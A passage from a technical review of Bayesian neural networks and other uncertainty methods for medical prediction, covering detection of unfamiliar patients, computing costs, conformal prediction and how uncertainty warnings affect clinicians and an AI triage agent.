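An AUC of 63% is far below even logistic regression's, so something went wrong in fitting this model. In Dusenberry and colleagues' study of the same hospital's records, every Bayesian neural network scored within about a point of the ordinary networks. The patients and inputs differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Bayesian neural networks can predict death from these records.

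The prior is one likely reason. Ulmer and colleagues used a mixture of two bell curves and suggest that it was not flexible enough for so many varied inputs. A simpler explanation is that it was too wide. They tried only scales between about 0.45 and 1.1 for both bell curves, whereas Dusenberry and colleagues chose scales of 0.15 to 0.29 after their search. With the scales chosen for MIMIC-III, a first-layer unit's weighted sum of 588 inputs of typical size 1 has a standard deviation of about 16 before training.

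The penalty makes this worse. The chosen network has about 16,000 weights, and by the arithmetic used earlier for variational training, moving them all away from the prior would add very roughly 30,000 nats to the penalty. Perfect predictions for the 14,800 training stays would improve the fit by only about 5,800 nats compared with giving everyone the average risk, and the achievable gain is smaller because death can't be predicted perfectly. Training therefore favors keeping most weights near the prior, where in this case they add a great deal of noise.

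The architecture and training also differed. Ulmer and colleagues used small networks on summary statistics instead of a recurrent network, and they trained them for at most ten passes through the data. They report that they had difficulty getting Bayes by Backprop to converge with any of the settings they tried.

This casts doubt on the apparent success of Bayes by Backprop at detecting multiplied values, which Ulmer and colleagues themselves attribute to underfitting. It does not improve the detection results of the better-fitted methods.

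### Density models as a separate alarm

Another approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model on the records without the diagnoses. An autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to compress each record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. It learns to rebuild records like those in its training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar patient. Density models estimate directly how common similar records were in the training data.

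Meijerink and colleagues found that ensembles were best at ranking ordinary patients by how likely the prediction was to be wrong, but were poor at flagging unfamiliar patients, where autoencoders did better. In Ulmer and colleagues' tests, density models were the most reliable at recognising multiplied values and records from the other database, though they also struggled with most of the held-out groups.

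*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) reports a larger comparison on eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data. It included no networks with sampled weights, but its results are a baseline that a Bayesian method would have to beat. The table gives the detection AUC in percent for models trained on MIMIC-IV. In the age test, the models were trained only on patients over 70.

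| Detector | Other database | Other ages | One value × 10 | One value × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.8 | 56.8 | 76.4 | 86.6 |
| Distance inside a residual network | 99.7 | 55.4 | 72.4 | 85.4 |
| Confidence of the same network | 19.5 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 23.1 |
| Confidence of a transformer | 66.1 | 53.4 | 48.4 | 62.9 |

The second row uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a case lies from the average training case, allowing for correlations between variables. Suppose creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.95. A patient with both values one standard deviation above average has a distance of 1.0, but the distance is 6.3 if one value is a standard deviation above average and the other is a standard deviation below, although neither value is unusual by itself. Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed the distance separately for each outcome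 from the numbers inside the classifier, so it needs no second network.

The residual network's confidence rose on records from the other database, which made it misleading as a warning. The distance measure, taken from the same network, detected those records almost perfectly, so the network contained useful information that was missing from its predicted probabilities. A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty also comes from predicted probabilities, which may partly explain its difficulty in detecting unfamiliar records.

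None of the detectors picked up the change in age well, probably because the records of older and younger patients overlap so heavily. If the hospital knows what differs, as it usually does with age or scanner model, a simple rule based on that field will work better than any of these methods. If the difference isn't recorded and the records look alike, the hospital can only tell whether the predictions are still accurate by checking outcomes in the new group.

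A density alarm also can't show whether the classifier is wrong about an unfamiliar patient. In Ulmer and colleagues' study, ordinary networks trained on one database and tested on the other had an AUC of 87%, slightly higher than on the database they were trained on, even though the two sets of records hardly overlap. A hospital that referred every flagged patient would have referred nearly everybody for no clear benefit. The alarm seems more useful for catching corrupted entries and alerting staff to retest the classifier than for deciding individual cases.

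### How averaging over weights can hurt

The approximate methods above mostly failed by being too confident, but a nearly exact posterior can fail in the opposite way. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) investigates why networks sampled by HMC had done so badly on corrupted photographs.

The simplest case is an input that is zero for every training patient, such as the result of a test that the first hospital never ordered. The weights on that input multiply zero, so they have no effect on the likelihood, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, their posterior is the same as their prior. In ordinary training, by contrast, weight decay pulls these weights to zero, and the network learns to ignore the input.

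Suppose a second hospital does order the test, and a patient's result is 5. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3, the unused weight adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 to a hidden unit's sum. If the sum would otherwise be zero and the unit replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is 0.6 instead of 0. This shifts the averaged prediction even though the training data held no information about the input, and many such inputs can outweigh what the network did learn. In a linear model, the random amounts would cancel out in the average score.

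Izmailov and colleagues prove the same for any weighted sum of inputs that is constant across the training data, not only for an input that is always zero. The earlier example of creatinine and urea is such a case, and the wide spread for a patient in whom they diverged is still a fair warning. But in a neural network, the same noise can make the average predicted risk less accurate than the prediction of a single trained network, so a hospital that acts on the average may do worse than if it had used the single network.

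In experiments on handwritten digits, fog or a change in brightness reduced one HMC network's accuracy to chance level, while an ensemble stayed above 90%. Rotating or shifting the digits did little harm, as the theory suggests, because such changes largely preserve the relations between neighbouring pixels. Cooling the posterior didn't help much overall.

Their remedy is a prior on the first layer that is narrow wherever the training data hardly vary. Along each direction in the data, the prior variance is

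$$\alpha\,\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the training inputs in that direction, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This brought the HMC networks roughly level with ensembles on most shifts, although on some, such as changes in contrast, an ordinary network was still better.

Using the new prior amounts to assuming that whatever was constant in training doesn't matter. This assumption suits noise in the corner of an image but is riskier for laboratory tests, because creatinine and urea may diverge for a medical reason and the spread of the predictions would hardly change.

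The problem should be worse in small data sets, where more combinations of inputs are constant by accident. With 588 inputs and 300 patients, at least 289 independent combinations don't vary. Hospitals with small tables of patient data are also the ones that can feasibly sample the posterior, so they should test this method on shifted data before relying on it. Izmailov and colleagues found that with few training examples, sampled networks could do worse than ordinary ones even without a deliberate shift.

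This theory doesn't explain dropout's failure on the Indian photographs. Izmailov and colleagues argue that dropout, ensembles and SWAG avoid the problem because they stay close to ordinary trained weights, and they report that mean-field inference also performs well under shift. Staying close to an ordinary network keeps the predictions steady, but it may also preserve that network's overconfidence. Why mean-field inference did better on those photographs remains unexplained.

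### Tests from 2025 and 2026

RETINA's networks date from 2022, and developers now often start from larger pretrained models. More recent studies add detail without overturning its main result.

The most encouraging result comes from *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025), which trained networks to outline tumours on one collection of breast ultrasound scans and tested them on another. Accuracy fell significantly, but higher uncertainty still went with lower accuracy, so the estimates kept some of their value. Outlining is a more forgiving test than diagnosis, however, because pixels at the edge of a tumour are both uncertain and often wrong on any machine, which guarantees some agreement between uncertainty and error. The paper also removed duplicate images from the training collection, a precaution worth copying because duplicates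 that end up in both the training and test sets make a network look better than it is.

In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to summarise the weight samples. They computed several measures from the same predictions, using six kinds of model, including dropout networks and ensembles. Some measures, such as mutual information, treat the samples as a distribution. Others use only the lowest and highest probability for each class. The two approaches can disagree about which patient is less familiar. For example, if one patient has nine samples of 0.10 and one of 0.50, and another has five of 0.35 and five of 0.65, the first patient's samples have a wider range (0.40 against 0.30) but a smaller standard deviation (0.12 against 0.15).

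The 14 benchmarks include Camelyon17 tissue slides from familiar and unfamiliar scanners. Neither approach was consistently better, and the choice of uncertainty measure affected the detection of unfamiliar images more than it affected referral. A poor detection score may therefore reflect the measure as much as the network, and a developer can try several measures on stored predictions with almost no extra computation.

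Gheiji and colleagues have also made shift testing a teaching exercise, in which students corrupt radiographs and measure how well each method's uncertainty separates the corrupted images from clean ones. This is a sensible first exercise, but Ulmer and colleagues warn that success on artificial corruption does not guarantee success on real patients, and RETINA's networks went wrong on real photographs from a screening population. None of these newer studies repeats RETINA's test of referral for a diagnosis in a new country, so there is still no good evidence that current methods would pass it.

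## Counting the cost and comparing simpler methods

No method in the last section handled every kind of unfamiliar patient, so a hospital has good reason to ask what each method costs and whether an ordinary network would work as well. For most image classifiers, the extra computing is cheap, but tuning the network and rechecking it after every change cost more. In a November 2026 benchmark on photographs, a Bayesian network was slightly better than an ordinary one at deciding which cases to withhold, but no better at recognising unfamiliar images.

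### What each method needs

The table assumes a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights and one output, and 30 weight samples wherever the developer can choose the number.

| Method | Numbers stored (millions) | Training | Passes per patient | Extra tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 25 | One run | 1 | None |
| Mean-field variational | 50 | One run | 30 | Prior, starting widths, weight of the divergence term |
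| Monte Carlo dropout | 25 | One run | 30 | Rate and position of dropout layers |
| Laplace, last layer | 29 | One run, then one pass through the training data | 1 | Width of the prior |
| Ensemble of five | 125 | Five runs | 5 | Almost none |
| Markov chain sampling | 750 | One or more long chains | 30 | Prior, step size, convergence checks |

At this size, only the batch-based samplers are realistic for the last row, because full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took tens of millions of passes through the training data on a much smaller network.

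The 30 passes take a lot of computation only if random weights occur early in the network. If they are all in the output layer, the software can run the fixed layers once and repeat only the output layer. For ResNet-50, this adds about 60,000 multiplications to the roughly 4 billion in a full pass.

Published timings need careful reading. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that a five-member ensemble took about four times as long to make predictions as one dropout model. But by the count in the table, a dropout network with 30 passes would be slower than the ensemble. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) logged 505 seconds for an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, 598 for a Laplace fit including the original training, and 2,444 for five networks. It warns that the timers covered different steps for different methods. The same log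 includes peak graphics memory, which the table omits and which was 9.9 gigabytes for the Laplace fit and 0.7 for ordinary training.

### A budget for 1,000 scans a day

With 30 passes for each of 1,000 scans, the network makes 30,000 passes a day, or about 120 trillion multiplications. A graphics processor that sustains a modest one trillion multiplications a second finishes in two minutes. An ordinary network would take four seconds. If the processor draws 300 watts, the day's predictions use about 0.01 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

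With 30 passes, each scan takes 0.12 seconds instead of 0.004. The delay doesn't matter in a screening programme where a radiologist opens the films an hour later, but it does for live video such as endoscopy. At 25 frames a second, the software has 0.04 seconds per frame, enough for 10 passes but not 30. The delay can also matter for CT. If the network reads 300 slices separately, 30 passes take 36 seconds per scan and ten hours for the day's thousand scans, so the hospital would need several processors to keep up with urgent cases.

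Small devices without a graphics processor are slower still. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* measured ResNet-18, a smaller image network, on a Cortex-A76, a type of chip found in cheap single-board computers. A mean-field network with 30 samples took 14.7 seconds per image, or about four hours for 1,000 images.

The same paper proposes treating every unit's output as a bell curve and calculating its mean and variance layer by layer, so that one pass replaces the thirty. This took 0.16 seconds, a 93-fold speedup. But most of the speedup came from optimising the code. The 14.7 seconds for sampling is 30 times the 0.49 seconds of an unoptimised ordinary pass, and an optimised ordinary pass took only 0.013 seconds. Thirty optimised passes would take about 0.4 seconds, plus the time to draw the weights, so the single pass is perhaps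 two or three times faster than well-written sampling. It can also be much less accurate. On CIFAR-10 it nearly matched the sampled network, but on the harder CINIC-10 photographs accuracy fell from 81.5% to 63.9%.

### Costs outside the table

A search for good settings can easily take more compute than the final training run. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), a dropout network's accuracy peaked at dropout rates between 8% and 18%, while weight decay made little difference, so a developer who skips the search may get a worse classifier. If one training run takes three hours, trying five dropout rates takes 15 hours, as long as training a five-member ensemble, which needs no search.

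Random draws also make the output vary. Suppose a patient's risk averages 12% over all possible weight samples, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the hospital investigates any risk above 10%. With 30 fresh samples each time, the average falls below the threshold in about one run out of seven, so the same scan can lead to different decisions from one run to the next. The developer can make the result repeatable, though no more accurate, by storing a fixed set of weight samples or the random seed that generates them. With dropout, every patient should get the same set of masks, because otherwise the result can depend on which other scans were in the batch.

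After every update to the network, the developer has to redraw the reliability diagram, reset the referral threshold and repeat the tests on unfamiliar patients, preferably with cases that played no part in earlier choices. For example, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.2 widens the spread of a patient's score by half if the weights stay the same, so many more patients would exceed the old threshold. If two radiologists each label 500 new scans at five minutes per scan, the labeling alone takes about 83 hours of their combined time.

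Clinicians' time also accounts for most of the daily budget. At five minutes a scan, referring 20% of 1,000 daily scans takes about 17 hours of reading. A method that needs to refer only 19% for the same number of missed errors saves 50 minutes a day, which easily justifies two minutes on a graphics processor. The referral curve shows whether a Bayesian network achieves this.

### Making 1% of the weights random

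In *Sparse Bayesian Networks*, Abboud, Lombaert and Kadoury (2024) tried to reduce the computation needed for training. They trained an ordinary network, found the weights with the largest gradients and gave only those a distribution. They then trained the network again with variational inference, starting from the ordinary network's weights. They tested versions in which 1% to 80% of the weights had distributions, using five weight samples throughout.

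The classification experiment used ResNet-18 and 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. With 1% of its weights random, the network performed about as well as a five-member ensemble and had about 80% fewer parameters. A fully Bayesian network needed 30 times as much computation to train as the 1% version, and its accuracy was 20% lower. In a second task, outlining lung nodules on CT scans, the 1% network's overlap with the radiologists' outlines was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the fully Bayesian network.

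The saving in parameters is mostly the difference between storing one network and storing five. The fully Bayesian network is also a weak baseline. Abboud and colleagues attribute its poor results to slow convergence, and their standard normal prior, which is very wide for a network with 11 million weights, probably contributed. Results got worse as the share of random weights rose, so 1% may be no better than none. This can't be checked on the main chart, which leaves out the ordinary network. Some of the random weights are near the input, so every sample needs a full pass and the method saves little computation at prediction time.

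*BMDS-Net* (2026), which outlines brain tumours on MRI, makes only the final layer Bayesian. That added 30 passes through the training data to the original 150, making training about a fifth longer.

### Fewer bits

Networks normally store each number in 32 bits. Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, used fewer bits for a small mean-field network trained on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. At 4 bits, the network needs an eighth of the memory. A mean-field ResNet-50 would shrink from 200 megabytes to 25, a quarter of the size of an ordinary 32-bit ResNet-50.

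At 4 bits, accuracy was 97.3% and the AUC for telling pictures of clothing from digits was 86.4%, compared with 97.6% and 84.7% at full precision. At 3 bits, accuracy was still 96.8%, but the AUC fell to 74.7%. At 2 bits, the network did no better than chance. A developer who compresses a clinical classifier and rechecks only its accuracy could therefore miss serious damage to the uncertainty estimates. The exact precision at which this damage begins is less certain, because these figures seem to vary for other reasons too. When Borras and colleagues compressed the stored means and standard deviations but not the weights drawn from them, the 3-bit network had an AUC of 93.1%, higher than the full-precision network's.

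They also describe work by Lin and colleagues that is closer to hospital practice. Converting a mean-field ResNet-50 to 8 bits made predictions up to 6.9 times faster and cut memory use to a quarter. A tissue-slide classifier converted to 8 bits in the same way kept the quality of its uncertainty estimates on shifted data.

### Hardware that supplies the randomness

A memristor is an electronic component whose conductance can store a weight. Programming it twice to the same setting gives slightly different values. This variation is a problem in an ordinary network, but a Bayesian network can use it as a ready source of weight samples. In *Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks*, Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues (2023) used this approach to classify heartbeats. Because a memristor's average conductance and variability are physically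 linked, they used two memristors per weight and added a training penalty that kept each weight's distribution within what the devices could produce.

Their network had 32 inputs, 16 hidden units and nine outputs, and they programmed 50 copies onto 75 chips. It classified 75% of heartbeats correctly, compared with an average of 79% for the same Bayesian network in software and 80% for an ordinary neural network. Its epistemic uncertainty picked out a type of arrhythmia that was missing from the training data, with an AUC of 99%.

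Bonnet and colleagues estimate that a finished chip would use 0.7 to 2.5 billionths of a joule per heartbeat, compared with 170 millionths of a joule on a microcontroller. The chip figure is a projection, because the circuits that use the most power were outside the chips they tested. But the microcontroller would use only about 17 joules a day, assuming 100,000 heartbeats, and a coin-cell battery holds roughly 2,400 joules. The saving would matter more for an implant that has to last ten years than for a patch worn for two weeks.

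Light can also supply the randomness. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Borras and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light*, drew 70.4 billion samples a second from the fluctuations of a light source. Such machines can't produce every distribution that training might require. In simulations of ResNet-18, Borras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Co-Design for Photonic Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that 4-bit inputs did little harm. With noise proportional to each weight, detection of unfamiliar images held up only if the machine could keep the noise below about 45% of the weight's value, and their reference machine can go down to 23%. None of this solves a pressing problem for a hospital whose predictions already take two minutes a day.

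### How an ordinary network compares

The benchmark in *probly* tested 24 methods on ImageNet photographs, all with ResNet-50 and three training runs each. The withholding score in the table is the accuracy on the remaining photographs, averaged over all withholding rates. The last two columns give the AUC for detecting unfamiliar images. "Near" images show objects that resemble the training classes, and "far" images show textures and wildlife. All figures are percentages.

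| Method | Withholding score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Mean-field variational | 93.0 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Laplace | 91.6 | 78.5 | 82.1 |
| Ensemble of ten | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Same ensemble, using ranges | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |

The mean-field network tied for fourth place at deciding which photographs to withhold, the ordinary network tied for seventh, and dropout tied for tenth. The best method beat the ordinary network by 0.8 points, and part of that gain came from better predictions rather than better uncertainty. The ensemble was clearly ahead of the ordinary network on far images but barely ahead on near ones. Mean-field inference and dropout did no better than the ordinary network on either.

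The settings explain some of this. The mean-field network started from pretrained weights, with a narrow prior centred on them, so it may have stayed close to an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, where it was trained from scratch, it had the third-lowest withholding score of 27 methods, and its AUC for far images was 83.5%, compared with 91.2% for the ordinary network. The dropout rate was 0.5, well above the range that worked best on the astronomical spectra, and dropout might do better with tuning.

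The last row of the table uses the same ten networks as the row above, but takes the lowest and highest probability for each class instead of averaging them. This improves detection without further training. Putting ten output layers on one shared network takes less computation, but it detected far images poorly, with an AUC of 73.3% on ImageNet and about 50%, or chance, on CIFAR-10. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, recommends a version that adds a penalty to push the output layers apart, and reports that it gave the fastest predictions of all the approaches he tested.

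None of these photographs came from patients, and clinical results are more mixed. Averaging over dropout samples improved referral in the retinal study by Leibig and colleagues. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a similar success on brain MRI. After the 5% of scans with the highest dropout entropy were withheld, accuracy on the rest was about 98%. An output trained to predict confidence needed less computation but failed. An ordinary network's own entropy is a simpler alternative than that output because it needs no extra training.

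Test-time augmentation, another simpler method, keeps the weights fixed and alters the image. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared it with dropout on four image collections, using two, four or six passes and two measures of uncertainty. Augmentation was better at finding badly outlined images in all 24 comparisons. Six passes are few for dropout, but a hospital with a tight time limit might not allow more. Augmentation needs testing too, since it made one of MacRae and colleagues' cancer models worse.

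### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of diagnoses that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any classifier and needs only one pass per patient:

1. Set aside $n$ calibration patients whom the classifier did not train on.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct diagnosis.
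3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose probability is at least $1-q$.

With 99 calibration patients and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If $q$ is 0.85, a patient with probabilities of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.20 for Covid-19 and 0.10 for no finding gets the set "pneumonia or Covid-19". If the classifier had given pneumonia 0.95, the set would contain only pneumonia.

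The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct diagnosis. In the notation of *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026),

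$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathcal{C}(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\mathcal{C}(X)$ is the set for patient $X$ and $Y$ is the correct diagnosis. The probabilities don't have to be well calibrated, and there is no prior. A poor classifier simply gives larger sets.

The 90% coverage is an average over both patients and possible calibration groups. With a single group of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Coverage can vary much more between patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin classifier used on a population that is 95% white and 5% black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients still averages just over 90%. In the paper's test on skin lesions, the sets included the right answer more often than intended for ordinary moles and less often than intended for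 melanoma.

Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can guarantee exactly 90% coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about the data. A calibration group contains too few patients just like the new one, if any, to estimate coverage for that patient. The benchmark in *probly* measured the effect on microscope images of mouse bone labelled by several experts. The prediction sets met the 90% target on average, but for about a quarter of the images they covered less than 90% of the experts' answers.

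Developers can calibrate a known group separately if it is large enough. A 90% guarantee for melanoma requires at least nine melanoma patients in the calibration data, and a 95% guarantee requires 19. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that forecasts of Alzheimer's disease under-covered high-risk patients. This could be corrected for most groups but not for the rarest, some of which had fewer than 20 calibration patients. Calibrating on the patients most similar to each new one is less dependable. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), this method often produced much larger prediction sets that changed with the random seed.

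The guarantee also no longer holds when patients or equipment change, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) states. A classifier calibrated on adults can return a confident set of one diagnosis for a child's film. With only two possible diagnoses, the set contains both whenever the smaller probability is at least $1-q$. That probability ranks patients exactly as entropy does, so in this case conformal prediction gives the hospital a well-founded threshold for referral but finds no errors that entropy would miss.

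### Needs that justify the cost

An ordinary network with temperature scaling is the sensible starting point for calibrated risks and referral among patients similar to those in the training data. A hospital can add dropout or an ensemble if its own referral curve shows that this would save clinicians more time than the extra checking takes. If the hospital needs a stated error rate, conformal prediction provides one but requires a group of patients for calibration.

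The need to recognise very unfamiliar images can justify making more than one prediction per case, though not necessarily using a fully Bayesian network. In the *probly* benchmark, the Laplace fit matched ten separately trained networks on such images, and it needs only one training run. Choosing which cases to label next is a weaker reason than theory suggests. On one tabular dataset, an ordinary network averaged 89.0% accuracy when it picked the cases where its top two probabilities were closest, compared with 87.5% for picking at random. A mean-field network choosing by epistemic uncertainty averaged 31.6%.

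A Bayesian neural network is easiest to justify when the model is small and its users need a distribution over each patient's risk, for example to decide whether to pay for a further test or a larger study. The developer can sample the posterior of such a model in minutes. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) found that, on an image network with 76,106 weights, sampling gave better uncertainty estimates than faster approximations and took negligible extra time. A mean-field network of 25 million weights is much harder to justify, because it needs more delicate tuning than the other single-run methods and has not yet shown a consistent advantage over the ordinary network it replaces.

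## Presenting the uncertainty to clinicians and software agents

A good uncertainty estimate helps a patient only if the clinician or software agent that receives it acts on it. In a 2026 experiment, a software agent caught more of a chest X-ray classifier's errors when it received a yes-or-no warning than when it received the underlying numbers. Few studies have tested clinicians in the same way. In the largest one covered here, clinicians missed more of the treatments their patients needed when the software withheld its answer than when they worked without the software.

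### Five ways to present one result

For the patient discussed earlier, four weight samples gave a risk of 2% and a fifth gave 52%. The average risk is 12% and the spread is 20 percentage points. A developer could present this in at least five ways.

| Form | What the clinician sees | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Risk 12%, spread 20 points | Which measure of uncertainty to show |
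| Interval | Risk 12%, range 2% to 52% | How much of the distribution to cover |
| Category | Raised risk, high uncertainty | Where each category begins |
| Flag | Risk 12%, "check this result" | One threshold |
| Silence | No result, and the scan goes to a radiologist | One threshold, and who reads the scan |

Showing the uncertainty as a number or an interval keeps the most information, but clinicians can't interpret a spread of 20 points unless they know what is usual for this classifier. A flag or a withheld prediction needs no interpretation, but it doesn't show how close the patient's uncertainty was to the threshold. The developer sets that threshold by the methods described earlier.

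Products can combine these forms. EchoGo Heart Failure 2.0 checks ultrasound videos for one type of heart failure. According to its clearance summary, reproduced by the medical software company Innolitics, the product reports a yes-or-no classification and a score from 0 to 100%, with a histogram of scores from patients whose diagnosis is known. It gave no classification for 7.4% of patients in its main test.

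### A chest X-ray classifier with dropout

Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, trained a classifier on 137,593 chest X-rays from a hospital in Aachen to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. They measured the spread of its outputs over 30 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1, and took the prediction itself from a separate pass with dropout off.

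They also trained the same network on subsets of the data, the smallest with about 138 X-rays. At every stage of training, the spread on the validation X-rays was lower with more training data. This is a better result than MacRae and colleagues got with dropout on a few hundred cancer patients. But every network made 150 passes through its own subset, so the largest run took about a thousand times as many training steps as the smallest. Some of the difference in spread may therefore come from longer training.

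The spread also rose with overfitting. The loss on the validation X-rays fell for the first 20 to 30 passes through the data and then climbed, and the spread followed nearly the same curve, even while the predictions stayed close to 0 or 1. The dropout rate was fixed, so the change must come from the weights, which may grow as the network overfits.

Hauke and colleagues then tested how well the spread identifies individual errors. Ranking predictions by their distance from 0.5 detected the classifier's mistakes with an AUC of 74%. Adding the spread raised this to 77%, a gain of 2.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.3). They didn't test the average of the 30 passes by itself. That average had worked about as well as the spread in Leibig and colleagues' retinal study, so it isn't clear that a hospital needs the spread to get this gain.

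### Raw numbers or a warning

For the second half of the study, Hauke and colleagues gave 500 test cases to an agent built on GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI. For each finding, the agent either accepted the classifier's answer or asked for a further check, such as a second reading by a radiologist or a CT scan. The experiment had four versions, with identical instructions apart from the data:

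- the prediction alone, as raw numbers;
- the prediction and the spread, as raw numbers, with typical values of the spread for comparison;
- a warning of "elevated risk" or "normal", calculated from the prediction alone;
- the same kind of warning, calculated from the prediction and the spread.

A logistic regression fitted on the validation X-rays produced the warnings. The table compares the two agents whose data included the spread. Findings are "unreliable" if their spread is above the median.

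| Result | Raw numbers | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors sent for a check | 63% | 79% |
| Unreliable findings sent for a check | 66% | 84% |
| Unreliable findings confidently misdiagnosed | 8.5% | 2.7% |

Both agents in the table had information from the spread, so the fall from 8.5% to 2.7% measures the effect of the format, not what the Bayesian signal adds. A warning based on the prediction alone raised the share of errors caught by 11 percentage points, and a developer can get that improvement from an ordinary network. The clearest measure of the Bayesian contribution is the 2.3-point gain in AUC. Including the spread in the warning increased the rise in errors caught from 11 to 16 points, so the spread may add more in a usable form, but Hauke and colleagues don't report a test of that difference.

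Much of the fall in misdiagnoses came from the agent accepting fewer unreliable findings. With raw numbers, it accepted 34% of them and was wrong about a quarter of those it accepted. With the warning, it accepted 16% and was wrong about a sixth. If it had accepted 16% at the old error rate, misdiagnoses would still have fallen to about 4%. The agent asked for roughly three extra checks for each misdiagnosis it avoided, which seems worthwhile if the checks find the right answer.

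The agent with the warning did about as well as the classifier's own error detector. A fixed rule that sends every flagged finding for a check would therefore have caught about as many errors without a language model. The agent might still help choose which check to order, but the experiment didn't score that choice.

All the X-rays came from one institution, and no clinician took part. GPT-5.1 both wrote the request notes and made the decisions. A newer model might make better use of the raw numbers. Hauke and colleagues say that the clinical value still needs to be validated with human clinicians.

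### Clinicians shown a confidence level

The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only two studies that tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this information improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI reported high certainty. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts.

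*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern in breast cancer diagnosis. When the software showed low confidence, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer. High confidence didn't significantly change trust or agreement, but it was associated with a small drop in performance. This may be because displaying high confidence discouraged people from checking the software, which was right about 80% of the time.

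Flagging low-confidence predictions can't help clinicians catch errors that the software makes with high confidence. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts images of blood cells with a prediction and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. But half of the wrong predictions carried a low uncertainty score, and nobody saw the images without a score, so the study can't show whether the scores helped.

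Wang and colleagues then showed the experts which parts of the image contributed most to the uncertainty score, which measured how badly a network reconstructed the image and did not come from weight samples. The experts' confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and to fall for wrong predictions with a high score. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with a low score. In four responses, confidence in the wrong answer rose because the explanation matched the expert's doubts.

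The same method works on patient records. Its explanations are more useful to a clinician than a bare score because they can suggest what to ask next. In a lung cancer example, the method attributed about half of the uncertainty to the entry "smoker: yes", and an oncologist replied that the model needed data on how much the man smoked.

### Uncertainty maps for spinal tuberculosis

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout in networks that outlined infected tissue on MRI scans. A coloured map showed where the outline was uncertain. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans, half of them with the map.

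With the map, average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds and trust in the outline rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Trust rose most among residents, the least experienced group, though there were only three. The map marked the wrong area in four of five obvious failures.

The rise in trust isn't necessarily good, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of good, middling and poor outlines, and a useful map should lower trust in the poor ones. Physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher when they saw the map (3.7 against 3.4), although the map doesn't change the outlines. Duan and colleagues didn't measure whether the physicians corrected more errors, so the reviews may have been faster because the physicians directed their attention better or because they checked less.

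No trial seems to have compared the accuracy of clinicians' diagnoses when they see the same classifier with and without its Bayesian uncertainty.

### When the software stays silent

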